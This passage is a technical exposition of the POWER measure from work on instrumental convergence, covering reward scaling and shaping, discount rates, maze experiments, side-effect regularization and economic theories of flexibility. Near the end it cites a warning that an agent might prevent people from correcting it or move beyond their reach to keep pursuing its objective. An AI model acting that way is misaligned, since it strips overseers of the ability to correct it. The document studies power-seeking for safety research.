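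**Success probabilities.** Treating every goal as all or nothing also avoids rewards of different sizes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a goal as a set of states in which a person has got what they wanted. The person's capability for that goal is 1 in any of those states, and elsewhere it is the probability of reaching such a state, discounted for delay. They point out that the fixed range from 0 to 1 prevents domination by "utility monsters", whose utility has no upper limit. They combine the capabilities with a logarithm instead of an average.

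Under this definition, an agent only has to reach a state. With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent at the shuttle has a capability of 0.9 for reaching the stopover, and an agent at the fork has the same capability for reaching the branch. The definition doesn't distinguish visiting a state from staying in it unless the state's description includes how long the agent has been there.

Goals that can be partly achieved are harder to handle. Someone who wants as much money as possible does not have a single threshold. One could replace that goal with ten, such as having at least $1,000, at least $2,000 and so on up to $10,000. But adding up the ten capabilities makes the desire for money count ten times as much as a desire with only one threshold. The number of thresholds chosen for a goal then affects its weight, just as the scale of its rewards did.

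None of these rules seems clearly right. Economists face the same problem when they try to add up different people's utilities, but they can at least ask how strongly each person feels. Most of the goals in D belong to nobody, so there is no strength of feeling to discover. Scaling by the gap between the best and worst attainable value is still a convention, but it seems the most defensible one for a general measure of power because it ignores unreachable states when the reference points are chosen sensibly.

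### Reward shaping

Multiplying by a constant is not the only change that leaves behaviour alone. Engineers often give a learning agent extra rewards for making progress, which can teach it a task faster. In potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, someone assigns a number Φ to each state, called its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward at each step:

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

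Over a whole path that starts at s and continues through s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. When γ is below 1, the last uncancelled term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s). Every policy's value from s falls by Φ(s), so the best policy doesn't change, but the optimal value of s falls by the same amount.

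That amount can differ from state to state, so shaping can reverse the ranking of two states. With uniform IID rewards and γ at 0.9, the average optimal value is 5 at the dead end and 6.5 at the fork. If shaping assigns a potential of 2 to the fork and the branch and 0 to every other state, the fork's average optimal value falls to 4.5, below the dead end's 5, even though the optimal policies stay the same.

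Shaping can also reverse which state has more POWER. In this example, it subtracts 0.2 from the reward of both the fork and the branch at every visit, which lowers the fork's POWER from 0.67 to 0.47, below the dead end's 0.50. No path connects the fork with the dead end, so no agent ever chooses between them, and no agent's behaviour changes.

If a crossroads led to both, shaping would also have to add 1.8 to the reward for taking the road to the fork, to make up for the lower rewards there. Turner's reward functions do not allow this, because they assign rewards to states and not to the roads between them. This restriction rules out most shaping in a connected world. Without it, using each goal's optimal value as the potential would give every state an optimal value of 0 for every goal. The same optimal behaviour would then be compatible with any ranking of states by average optimal value.

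This matters most when D is meant to describe the rewards of real systems. Turner and colleagues mention that an observer may not know the exact form of an agent's reward shaping. A D built from training rewards could make some states look powerful just because engineers placed bonuses on the way to them.

### Standardized reward functions

Researchers comparing reward functions have had to deal with both scale and shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) does this with a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. EPIC first corrects each reward function using average rewards over randomly drawn states and actions, so that any shaping cancels out. The distance is then √((1−ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two corrected functions. Correlation ignores scale, so a goal is at distance 0 from a copy of itself with rewards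 ten times as large. It is at distance 1 from its exact opposite.

Skalse and colleagues propose STARC, a family of distances that remove shaping from each reward function and then divide it by a measure of its size before comparing. STARC distances also account for how actions lead from state to state, which EPIC deliberately leaves out. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both upper and lower limits on the worst loss from optimizing one reward function in place of another. They show that EPIC gives neither, at least on their definition of the loss.

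These tools have mainly been used for other purposes. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) describes EPIC as typically used to benchmark algorithms and evaluate learned rewards, and uses it to match an agent's existing skills to new tasks. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) is also about comparing reward functions. None of these papers uses standardized rewards to measure power.

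One correction in *STARC* uses the value of a fixed reference policy as the potential. After this correction, the optimal value of a state is the best policy's value from that state minus the reference policy's value. Shaping cannot affect this difference, because it changes both values by the same amount.

Suppose the reference policy picks actions at random, rewards are uniform and IID, and γ is 0.9. The reference policy then has an average value of 5 from every state, so the corrected averages are 0 for the dead end, 0.79 for the shuttle and 1.5 for the fork. The ranking is the same as before, but zero now means that the agent has no choice that matters.

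With other reward distributions, the corrected measure can differ sharply from POWER. If the only goal is to be in the dead end, POWER gives the dead end the highest possible score, and the corrected measure gives it 0. An agent there has everything it wants, whatever it chooses. The score of 0 may be closer to what people mean by power, as with the prisoner who likes the cell. But the corrected score no longer measures how well the agent can do, and it depends on the choice of reference policy.

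Dividing by size would still require choosing a measure of size. This choice doesn't undermine the guarantees of Skalse and colleagues, because with finitely many states and actions, any two measures that meet their conditions agree to within constant factors, and the guarantees hold despite such factors. But in an average over goals, the factor can vary from one goal to the next, so it acts as a weight. The example of the ten rooms shows how easily this can change a ranking.

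### What the mean hides

Even on an agreed scale, averaging over goals loses information. Suppose a third room, the study, gives a reward of 1/2 under both the library goal and the workshop goal. All three rooms then have a POWER of 1/2, even though the study is mediocre for both goals and each of the other rooms is perfect for one goal and useless for the other.

An average can favour a state that the agent has no reason to enter under most goals, as with Turner's teleporter upgrade. Turner and colleagues give an example in which rewards are uniform and IID, in the limit as γ approaches 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the action that leads to the higher POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

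These numbers come from an example with three towns along a one-way road. An agent at a junction can enter the road at the first town or the second. It can stay in any town for good or move on to the next, but it can't go back. If it enters at the first town, it can settle in the best of all three, which gives 3/4. If it enters at the second, it can only settle in the better of the last two, which gives 2/3.

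The agent should enter the first town only if that town is the best place to stay, which is true for one goal in three. For all other goals, the agent should go straight to the second town, since the first is a detour.

The amounts at stake are very unequal, however. With γ at 0.99 and a goal that gives the three towns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, in order along the road, the detour through the first town lowers the agent's total discounted reward by about 0.7. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, skipping the first town lowers the total by about 40, because the agent can never go back and gets 0.5 at every step instead of 0.9.

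As γ approaches 1, the detour's effect on POWER vanishes, but missing the best town still lowers POWER. The first town is best for a third of the goals, and having it available raises their optimal value by 1/4 on average. It adds nothing for the other goals, so the average gain across all goals is 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

Turner and colleagues compare optimality probability to a median and POWER to a mean. Optimality probability counts each goal once, regardless of margin, so two goals that each lose 0.7 outweigh one that gains 40. This disagreement does not come from the choice of scale. At γ = 1, an agent in the first town can do at least as well as one in the second for every goal, so rescaling individual goals could not give the second town more POWER.

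## How the discount rate changes the ranking

The first of the three towns has more POWER than the second, by an amount that depends on the agent's patience. The lead is 1/12 when γ is close to 1 but shrinks to zero as γ approaches 0, because the third town is two steps from the first and an agent with γ near 0 counts only the next step.

γ sets the period over which POWER measures what an agent can achieve. After the rescaling by (1−γ)/γ, a reward t steps ahead has a weight of (1−γ)γ^(t−1). The average delay under these weights is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the average delay still count, and at γ = 0.99 more than a third of the weight lies beyond the hundredth step.

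A discount rate also needs a unit of time. At γ = 0.99, the average delay is 100 minutes for an agent that acts every minute and more than three months for one that acts once a day. If a daily model is converted to hourly steps, γ has to rise from 0.99 to about 0.9996 to keep the same horizon.

### The two limits

The scaling factor divides by zero when the discount rate γ is 0, and total reward can grow without bound when γ is 1. Turner and colleagues therefore define POWER at each of these rates as its limit as γ approaches that rate.

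At γ = 0, that value is the best expected reward at the next step, averaged over goals, so later steps don't affect it. If rewards are uniform and IID and the agent can enter any of n next states with certainty, it is n/(n+1).

At γ = 1, all that matters is the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, which Turner calls a recurrent state distribution. If each action has only one possible outcome, the agent eventually repeats a loop of states, which may consist of a single state. POWER is then the highest average reward of any loop the agent can reach, averaged over goals. Rewards received before the agent enters the loop don't count, however long it takes to get there.

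In the five-state world, the discount rate doesn't affect the POWER of the dead end or the fork. The shuttle's POWER equals the fork's at γ = 0, where both are 2/3, but falls to 7/12 at γ = 1. The stopover is as useful as the branch for a single step, but in the long run the agent can spend at most half its time at the stopover.

The conditions for maximum POWER also depend on γ. For continuous IID rewards, Turner proves that a state has maximum POWER at γ = 0 exactly when the agent can move from it to any state in one step. At γ = 1, the agent must instead be able to reach any state eventually and stay there.

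### States that swap places

Two simple states show how γ can reverse a ranking. From state A, the agent can go to any of three next states, all of which lead to the same terminal state. From state B, there is only one next state, but it leads to a choice of three terminal states. With uniform IID rewards, the best of three draws averages 3/4 and a single draw averages 1/2, so

POWER of A = (1−γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2

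POWER of B = (1−γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4

The agent has the same choice in both cases, once. At A the choice affects one step, and at B it affects every step after the first. A has more POWER when γ is below 1/2, and B has more when γ is above 1/2. The fork, which offers two permanent options at once, makes a useful third case:

| γ | A | Fork | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
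| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The ranking is different in each row of the table. As an example, Turner and colleagues compare B with a two-way choice, and the order of these two changes at γ = 2/3. Below that rate, the two-way choice ranks higher because having a third option doesn't make up for waiting a step.

A and B swap places at the same discount rate for any IID reward distribution, not just the uniform one. A's lead over B is (1−2γ) times the gap between the average of the best of three draws and the average of a single draw. The distribution affects the size of that gap, but the lead always reaches zero at γ = 1/2.

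A longer wait does move that point. Turner gives a formula for an agent that has to take ℓ forced steps before it reaches a state s. Under IID rewards, its POWER at the start is

(1−γ^ℓ) × the mean reward + γ^ℓ × the POWER of s

If B's three-way choice comes after ten forced steps instead of one, B overtakes A when γ reaches about 0.84. With a thousand forced steps, the threshold is about 0.995. So how close γ must be to 1 to count as "near 1" depends on the world.

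The ranking can also reverse when one state leads into an endless loop. In an example from the thesis, the first state offers a choice of two places, then a choice of three, and then a single terminal state. The second starts a five-step loop that offers 1, 3, 2, 1 and 1 places in turn. The first state has more POWER when γ is below about 0.74. Above that, the second has more, because its choices recur.

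The order of two states can change twice as the discount rate increases. Suppose a visitor to one house picks one of three rooms, passes through a single hallway, and then settles permanently in one of three more rooms. In a second house, the visitor chooses among two rooms, then nine, then two permanent ones. With uniform IID rewards, the second house has more POWER for γ between about 0.22 and 0.78, and less outside that range. Two states can therefore have the same order at a low and a high discount rate but the opposite order in between, whereas an order that holds under two reward distributions also holds under any mixture of them.

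### How smoothly POWER changes

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ, so it has no jumps and its rate of change is bounded. For A and B, the slope has magnitude 1/4, so raising γ by 0.1 changes each state's POWER by 0.025.

An agent's best plan, by contrast, can change abruptly as the discount rate γ changes. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can either settle at once in a place with a reward of, say, 0.95, or pass through a place with a reward of 0 and settle in one with a reward of 1. On the scale used for POWER, the first plan earns 0.95 and the second earns γ, so the best action switches when γ passes 0.95. The two plans are worth the same at that point, so optimal value does not jump.

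David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every goal has a discount rate above which its best plan stops changing. But no single rate below 1 is high enough for all goals. For example, at γ = 0.99, an agent with a reward of 0.995 in the nearer place would still switch plans if the rate rose closer to 1.

POWER is continuous in γ, so if one state has strictly more POWER than another in the limit at γ = 1, it also has more at every γ close enough to 1. Comparing the loops reachable from each state, which is often easy, can therefore show which state has more POWER when an agent discounts only a little.

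Turner's thesis makes the stronger claim that the whole ranking of states stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. For states whose POWER differs at γ = 1, this follows from continuity. For states whose POWER is equal there, the proof has a gap. The argument is that two POWER curves can change order only finitely many times because they are Lipschitz continuous, but two Lipschitz curves can cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, in smaller and smaller waves. The thesis conjectures that two different POWER curves meet at only finitely many discount rates, and a proof of this would close the gap.

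The result does hold for uniform IID rewards, and for any D with finitely many goals. In those cases each POWER curve consists of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the curves cannot keep crossing as γ approaches 1. For the usual choices of D, the ranking therefore stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, although the thesis gives no way to tell in advance how close that is.

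### Losses that an agent can undo

If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. This is because the agent can always move to the other state and follow the best plan from there, one step late. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

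At γ = 1, the time it takes to travel between states no longer affects their POWER. If an agent can get from s to s′ with probability 1, then s has at least as much POWER as s′, because the agent can travel to s′ and do whatever it would have done had it started there. If it can also get back with probability 1, the two states have equal POWER. All states therefore have the same POWER in a world where every state can reach every other. Turner proves that this holds even when actions have uncertain outcomes, since an agent that fails to reach a state at first can keep trying from wherever it ends up.

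For a perfectly patient agent, POWER falls only when the agent loses something it can't be sure of getting back. Bankruptcy doesn't lower POWER if the agent can be sure of rebuilding its fortune, nor does prison if the agent is certain to get out with the same options as before. Even a permanent loss has no effect if none of the lost loops was the best one for any goal.

When γ is slightly below 1, the effect of a long but temporary loss depends heavily on the exact value of γ. Suppose a prisoner has no choices for ten years, or 3,650 one-day steps, and then gets all the old options back. By the formula for forced steps, the prisoner's POWER above the mean reward is γ^3650 times what it will be on release. That factor is about 3% at γ = 0.999 and 96% at γ = 0.99999. Although both values of γ are close to 1, imprisonment causes an almost total loss of power at 0.999 and very little loss at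 0.99999.

At γ = 1, an agent can't increase its POWER by deliberate steps with certain results, because it already has at least as much POWER as it would have in any state it is certain to be able to reach. A student who is sure to be able to finish a degree, for example, already has all the POWER the degree will bring. An agent's POWER can rise only by chance, such as by winning a lottery that will put it permanently in either a high-POWER or a low-POWER state. Its POWER before the lottery is the average of the two, so it rises if the agent wins.

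In ordinary speech, the student gains power on graduating and the prisoner has lost it for ten years. POWER at γ = 1 is therefore better described as a measure of which futures are still open. That is reasonable to measure when the concern is permanent harm, but it poorly describes who has power today.

Whether a loss counts as reversible depends on how the environment is divided into states. Suppose an agent can move freely among four rooms and stay in any of them. With uniform IID rewards, its POWER at γ = 1 is 4/5, and it is still 4/5 after the agent has been locked in a cell and released. Now suppose the time in the cell leaves a permanent criminal record, so that each room has one state with the record and one without. Before being locked up, the agent can end up in any of eight states, so its POWER is 8/9. Afterwards it can reach only the four with the record, and its POWER falls to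 4/5. If the record matters for hardly any goal, the drop is an artifact of how the states were defined.

### Mazes at short and long horizons

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo ran experiments that show how these effects combine on larger maps, using grids where the agent can stay in its cell or move to an open neighbouring one. They sampled reward functions with IID rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, found the optimal policy for each, and averaged the results to get the POWER of every cell.

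On a 3×3 grid, the centre has the most POWER and the corners have the least. As γ approaches 0, POWER approaches 0.83 in the centre, 0.80 at the middle of a side and 0.75 in a corner, because the agent has five, four and three options respectively, including staying put. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 0.90 in every cell. This is the average of the best of nine draws, since the agent can walk to any cell and stay there.

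The more informative map is a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at the junctions, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. Cells of the same type have roughly the same POWER wherever they are in the maze. An agent with this discount rate gives 99% of the weight to its next step, so the rest of the maze hardly matters.

At γ = 0.99, the high values are instead concentrated around a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions that offer the same number of moves. The agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom right corner from one junction, but can reach any cell from the other in at most 7. The two have about the same POWER at the short horizon, but the more central one has more at the long horizon. A larger grid, with 220 open cells in the shape of a robot's face, showed the same kind of change between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

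These maps show the order of the cells better than the size of the differences, because the colours run from the lowest to the highest value. The result about neighbouring states gives a rough limit on those differences. An agent can reach the central junction from any cell in the maze in at most 7 steps, collecting an average reward of 1/2 at each step. No cell's POWER can therefore be more than about 0.03 below that junction's at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.01, a dead end's POWER is about 0.13 below that of a junction with three exits. As the horizon grows, fewer cells stand out and the differences in POWER shrink.

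Harris suggests that far-sighted agents might compete for the same few positions, because POWER is concentrated in fewer cells. The small gap in POWER counts against this, but the gap is larger when expressed as total reward. At γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.03 in POWER corresponds to about 3 units of discounted reward, or three steps' worth of the highest possible reward. An agent might well compete for that if it gave up little reward by competing. Harris draws no firm conclusion from the single-agent maps, which can't show whether agents would compete.

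Harris also states that POWER always increases with the planning horizon, which is true in these mazes but not in general. In the mazes, the agent can stay in any cell, so a patient agent can follow an impatient agent's route and stay longer at each stop, giving each cell the same share of the weight as before. It may also find a better route. But state A's POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.50 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because the agent can't remain in any of the three places it chooses between.

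The experiments cover only a few maps and one reward distribution. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), the last post in the series, says that its conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study, and that real-world rewards are sparser than uniform ones. The basic change from local to global position still seems reliable, since it follows from the definition whenever an agent can move back and forth and stay where it likes. Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, has released the code as POWERplay, so anyone can reproduce the figures or try other maps.

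### Whose discount rate?

POWER averages over goals but uses a fixed discount rate. Thorstad's restatement of the definition also treats rewards as uncertain and the discount rate as known. Even a definition that doesn't use a distribution over goals may need a fixed discount factor γ. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), the core of the account of human power compares positions separately for every utility function, but with one discount factor fixed in advance.

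If POWER is calculated with each agent's own discount rate, two people in the same position can differ in power. Suppose two heirs will each gain control of the same fortune in ten years. By this measure, the impatient heir has less power than the patient one, although either could do exactly what the other could. The agent's own rate is the obvious choice because a person who cares only about this week gets little from a pension. But how soon an agent wants something is arguably part of what it wants. If POWER is meant to describe a position, and averages over goals for that reason, it seems inconsistent to let it depend on the agent's patience.

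An artificial agent's discount rate may not describe its patience, because engineers may choose the discount factor to help the system learn. Lefebvre and Durand treat it as this kind of design choice in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*. Their results support the idea that a shorter planning horizon can be beneficial, especially when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. A company could therefore train a system with a short horizon and still care about what it achieves over several years.

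When the agent's discount rate is unknown, one could average over γ as well, but someone has to choose the distribution, as with goals. Two distributions that both look neutral can give different rankings. If γ is uniform between 0 and 1, states A and B tie at 0.625. If the average delay, 1/(1−γ), is instead uniform between 1 and 100 steps, the mean γ is about 0.95, and B scores 0.74 to A's 0.51.

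A more cautious approach is to accept only comparisons that hold at every discount rate. In the five-state world, the fork has more POWER than the shuttle, and the shuttle more than the dead end, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Under IID rewards, the relabelling argument of Turner and colleagues guarantees such an order if one state still has a useful option left over after its options are matched with the other state's. For such pairs, the choice of γ affects only the size of the difference in POWER. But for many other pairs, like A and B, the order depends on γ.

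A reader commenting on Harris's post asks whether babies would have more power than adults, since every decision in life closes off others. Harris agrees with the reasoning and suggests testing it by adding a death state that the agent enters after a set number of turns. The answer also depends on γ, because a baby has to wait before making most choices. Suppose a child must wait 15 years before choosing one of ten lifelong careers, while an adult can choose one of five now. With uniform IID rewards, steps of one year and careers that never end, the child has more POWER only if γ is above about 0.986, which corresponds to an average delay of more than 70 years.

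Few people would judge an adult's power over a period that long, which suggests that the horizon should depend on the question rather than the agent. Someone who wants to know what a burglar can do before the police arrive needs a horizon of minutes. Someone worried about a permanent loss of control needs a γ close to 1, and has to accept that temporary losses will barely count. Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for requiring an arbitrary horizon, and the same criticism applies to POWER if γ is set to 0.99 by habit. The criticism is weaker if the user justifies the rate and reports whether nearby rates change the ranking. For A and B, that means reporting that A has more power if the average delay is under two steps, and B has more if it is longer.

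## What the average means when the goal is not yet known

An agent that must act before it learns its goal has a practical reason to average over goals. Its actions affect how well it can later do at each goal it might have. To maximize expected reward, it has to weight those effects by the probability of each goal. In this case, D describes the agent's beliefs about its future goal, and POWER is part of calculating what to do before the goal is known.

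### A game with a late instruction

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes this situation as a game between a human and an AI assistant. Both can see the state of the world, but only the human knows the true reward function. The assistant knows D. At a random step, the human communicates the whole reward function. Until then, the assistant cannot learn more about it, and nothing the assistant does affects when the message comes. The assistant's score is its total discounted reward under the true reward function, including reward collected before the message.

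The paper's examples include an Uber driver without a passenger, who can wait where many likely passengers are close by, and an empty restaurant, which prepares for a range of possible orders. The paper is mainly concerned with side effects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room may break the furniture on its way, and correcting the reward afterwards won't repair the damage.

Once the message arrives, the assistant should follow an optimal policy for the goal. The open question is what it should do before then. Suppose the message comes at step t, when the assistant is in state sₜ. For a single goal R, the total discounted reward is

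R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ^(t−1) × R(sₜ₋₁) + γ^t × optimal value of sₜ

Now average this over D. The assistant doesn't know R before step t, so it takes the same route whatever the goal is. Each reward on the way can therefore be replaced by R̄, the average reward of that state over all the goals in D. The last term becomes the average optimal value of sₜ, and rearranging the definition of POWER gives

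average optimal value of sₜ = R̄(sₜ) + γ/(1−γ) × POWER of sₜ

Substituting this in and multiplying everything by 1−γ gives

value = (1−γ) × [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t × R̄(sₜ)] + γ^(t+1) × POWER of sₜ

This is Theorem 2.7 of the paper. If the outcomes of actions or the time of the message are uncertain, both terms become averages over the possible states and times.

The weights on the rewards in the bracket add up to 1−γ^(t+1), and POWER gets the remaining γ^(t+1), so the value is a weighted mean of the average reward on the way and POWER when the message comes. This also explains the two corrections that turn average optimal value into POWER. The first removes the reward of sₜ, because the assistant gets it whatever it decides after reading the message, so it belongs with the other rewards on the way. The second rescales the result to put POWER on the same scale as a reward per step.

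For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an assistant waits either in a lounge or at a station. The lounge is a terminal state with a reward of 0.6 under every goal. The station has a reward of 0, but trains run from it to two terminal towns. The assistant's goal is equally likely to be reaching either town. The lounge has a POWER of 0.6 and the station has a POWER of 1. If the message naming the town comes at step 3, waiting at the station is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is more than the lounge's 0.6. If it comes at step 4, waiting is worth 0.59. Guessing a town and leaving at once is worth 0.45, so the lounge is better whenever the message comes after step 3.

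Under IID rewards, every state has the same average reward, so the first term is the same for every route and only POWER matters. Only POWER matters at γ = 1 too, because rewards during a finite wait have no weight. If γ = 1 and every state can reach every other, the assistant's actions before the message make no difference. If the message never comes, the best the assistant can do is maximize average reward.

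The game also gives a reason to use the mean of optimal value instead of asking which action is best for most goals. In the earlier example of three towns along a one-way road, skipping the first town is best for most goals, but a patient agent that will learn its goal only on arrival should enter that town.

### When the message could come at any time

Turner and colleagues also consider an assistant that has the same probability p of learning its goal at every step. If the designers know only the average wait, this is the maximum-entropy choice. The assistant can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary MDP with a discount rate of (1−p)γ, in which each state has a reward of

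(1−p) × average reward + p × average optimal value

This makes the problem far easier to solve, since problems with hidden information are very hard in general.

With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.1, the discount rate while waiting is 0.891, which corresponds to an average delay of about 9 steps instead of 100. The average optimal value inside the reward is still discounted at 0.99. The assistant should therefore hurry to reach a good position before the message arrives, but judge how good that position is over a much longer period.

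Turner and colleagues tested this way of scoring in two small grid worlds, with the message at step 10. They compared an agent trained with attainable utility preservation (AUP) against one that pursued only the original reward. In the first grid, the careless route permanently pushes a crate into a corner. The AUP agent scored higher on 780 of 1,000 random goals, and its average lead across all 1,000 was 15.6. In the second grid, where the agent might bump into a pacing person, the AUP agent scored higher on only 493 goals, but its average lead was still 1.2 because its wins were larger than its losses. Turner and colleagues could not explain why the two grids differed.

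The theorem assumes that the human can always deliver the message, so it does not show that designers should build assistants that maximize POWER. The paper warns that in a shared world, an agent might prevent people from correcting it so that it can pursue its present objective, or wander too far away for them to reach it. An agent that gained POWER in these ways would do badly in the game, because it would never receive the true goal.

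The game also justifies averaging only over goals the agent might receive. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the right distribution D is hard to specify in practice.

### Flexibility in economics

Economists reached a similar formula decades earlier by thinking about people who are unsure of their future tastes. Tjalling Koopmans circulated a discussion paper, *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, in 1962. At a study week of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a decision maker who gives up some satisfaction now "to leave open more doors in the future". For example, a planner might build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though other machinery would be cheaper if the future mix of goods were known. Koopmans thought the idea was important but hard to formalize, and admitted that his 1962 speculations "did not carry very far".

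*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) formalizes this preference using choices between menus, from which a person will later pick one item. Someone with a fixed, known taste values a menu by its best item, so combining two menus gives a menu only as good as the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combined menu to be strictly better than either, and imposed two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it. And if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first must bring none either.

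For a finite set of items, a complete and consistent ranking of menus meets these conditions exactly when there is a list of possible tastes, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, such that

worth of a menu = best u₁ on the menu + best u₂ on the menu + …

The formula contains no probabilities. One can read each u as a probability multiplied by an intensity, but the ranking of menus doesn't determine the two separately. Suppose a diner values a menu of only fish or only curry at 0.5, and a menu with both at 1. The diner may be equally likely to want either dish and get a utility of 1 from the one they want. Or there may be a 90% chance of wanting fish, with a utility of about 0.56, and a 10% chance of wanting curry, with a utility of 5. Each menu has the same value under both accounts. The same interchange of weight and scale affects D.

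Other information can separate the two accounts. Ahn and Sarver (2013) add data on what people later pick from the menu. If the diner orders fish nine nights out of ten, the second account is right. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, instead lets the ranking of menus depend on information that an observer can also see, such as the weather.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let menus contain lotteries over items. This richer set of choices gives uniqueness results that were not possible in Kreps's model. But as Sher (2020) points out in *Neutral freedom and freedom as control*, the probabilities are unique only if the utilities are first put on a standard scale.

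The version with lotteries matches average optimal value almost exactly. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1−γ makes its entries add up to 1, so it becomes a lottery over states. Each starting state offers a menu of these lotteries, and each goal in D is a possible taste. The menu's worth is the average optimal value multiplied by 1−γ. An observer who saw only which starting states an agent preferred could therefore not infer D.

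In the game above, the goal arrives once and never changes, so POWER leaves out the value of being able to change course a second time. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2014) studies a person who remains uncertain about future tastes from one period to the next, which seems closer to how people live.

Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that economists could measure freedom this way. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, quotes him as arguing that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences", and that a usable concept has to rank every pair of menus. Arrow therefore gave each possible taste a probability and measured a menu by the expected utility of its best item.

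Foster gives the example of Kamala, a Bollywood fan who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. One film has a utility of 5 for her on a dancing night and −5 on a fighting night. Another has −3 and 3. If both kinds of night are equally likely, each film alone is worth 0, but a choice between them is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Adding a third film worth 0 on either night wouldn't increase that value, because she would never pick it.

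In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow wrote that he "mildly" supported the proposal. One objection is that it gives no value to options a person will certainly never use. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, imagines Ann, who is so loyal that she would never criticize the government. Arrow's measure gives no value to her freedom to do so, yet it would seem wrong to take that freedom away.

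Sher gives some options a value of their own, whether or not anyone will use them. Under his conditions, the total value of a menu is a weighted average of its usefulness to Ann and this extra value. The result is the same as if Ann's possible tastes ranged more widely than they really do. For POWER, that would mean adding goals to D that nobody expects the agent to have. This is a reason to use a D broader than anyone's beliefs about the agent's goals, but someone still has to judge which unused options matter.

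### Fortune and choice

Kamala's choice is worth 4 only because she knows her mood before she picks a film. If she had to pick first, she could expect 0. POWER can be divided in the same way:

POWER = what the best single policy earns without knowing the goal + the gain from fitting the policy to the goal

A state's POWER can be split into the part an agent could get without ever learning its goal and the gain from knowing the goal. An agent that never learns its goal should maximize the average reward R̄, so the first part is the POWER the state would have if R̄ were the only goal in D. The gain cannot be negative, because an agent that knows its goal can still follow the policy that maximizes R̄. Decision analysts call this kind of gain the expected value of perfect information.

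In the five-state world with uniform IID rewards, an agent at the fork earns 1/2 on average whatever it does, as long as it doesn't know its goal. If it knows, it can settle in the better of two states and earn 2/3. So

2/3 = 1/2 + 1/6

The split is 1/2 + 0 at the dead end and, when γ is 0.9, about 0.50 + 0.09 at the shuttle. The first part is 1/2 in every state, so POWER ranks the states only by the gain. POWER ranks them this way for any D that stays the same when the states are relabelled, because every state then has the same average reward.

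Late information reduces only the gain from that information. If an agent waits at the fork until the message arrives at step t, its position is worth 1/2 + γ^(t+1)/6. When γ is 0.9 and the message arrives at step 10, the gain falls from 0.17 to about 0.05.

Under other distributions, a state can have high POWER because it is fortunate, even if the agent has no choices there. In the earlier tie, where D gives the dead-end goal a weight of 1/7, the dead end and the fork both have a POWER of 4/7. The fork's POWER is 3/7 + 1/7 and the dead end's is 4/7 + 0, where the second term is what the agent gains by learning its goal.

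Some accounts of power would give that agent none. The political theorist Brian Barry defined power as an individual's ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the individual desires. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses this definition, which Barry used to separate power from luck. An agent in the dead end can't change any outcome, so on Barry's account it is merely lucky.

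Sher's work on neutral freedom reaches a similar conclusion. He measures freedom by the preferences of an imaginary judge who values flexibility but doesn't favour any outcome in advance. All single-item menus then offer the same amount of freedom, and any larger menu offers more. When assessing a voter's influence, such judges agree with the Banzhaf index, a standard measure based on the chance that one person's vote decides the result.

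Sher also considers a doubt about this neutrality. A person would choose bliss in many more situations than suffering, which could be a reason to rank a menu containing only bliss above one containing only suffering, even though neither offers a choice and one might therefore call them equally unfree. POWER ranks the bliss menu higher whenever D gives bliss a higher average reward.

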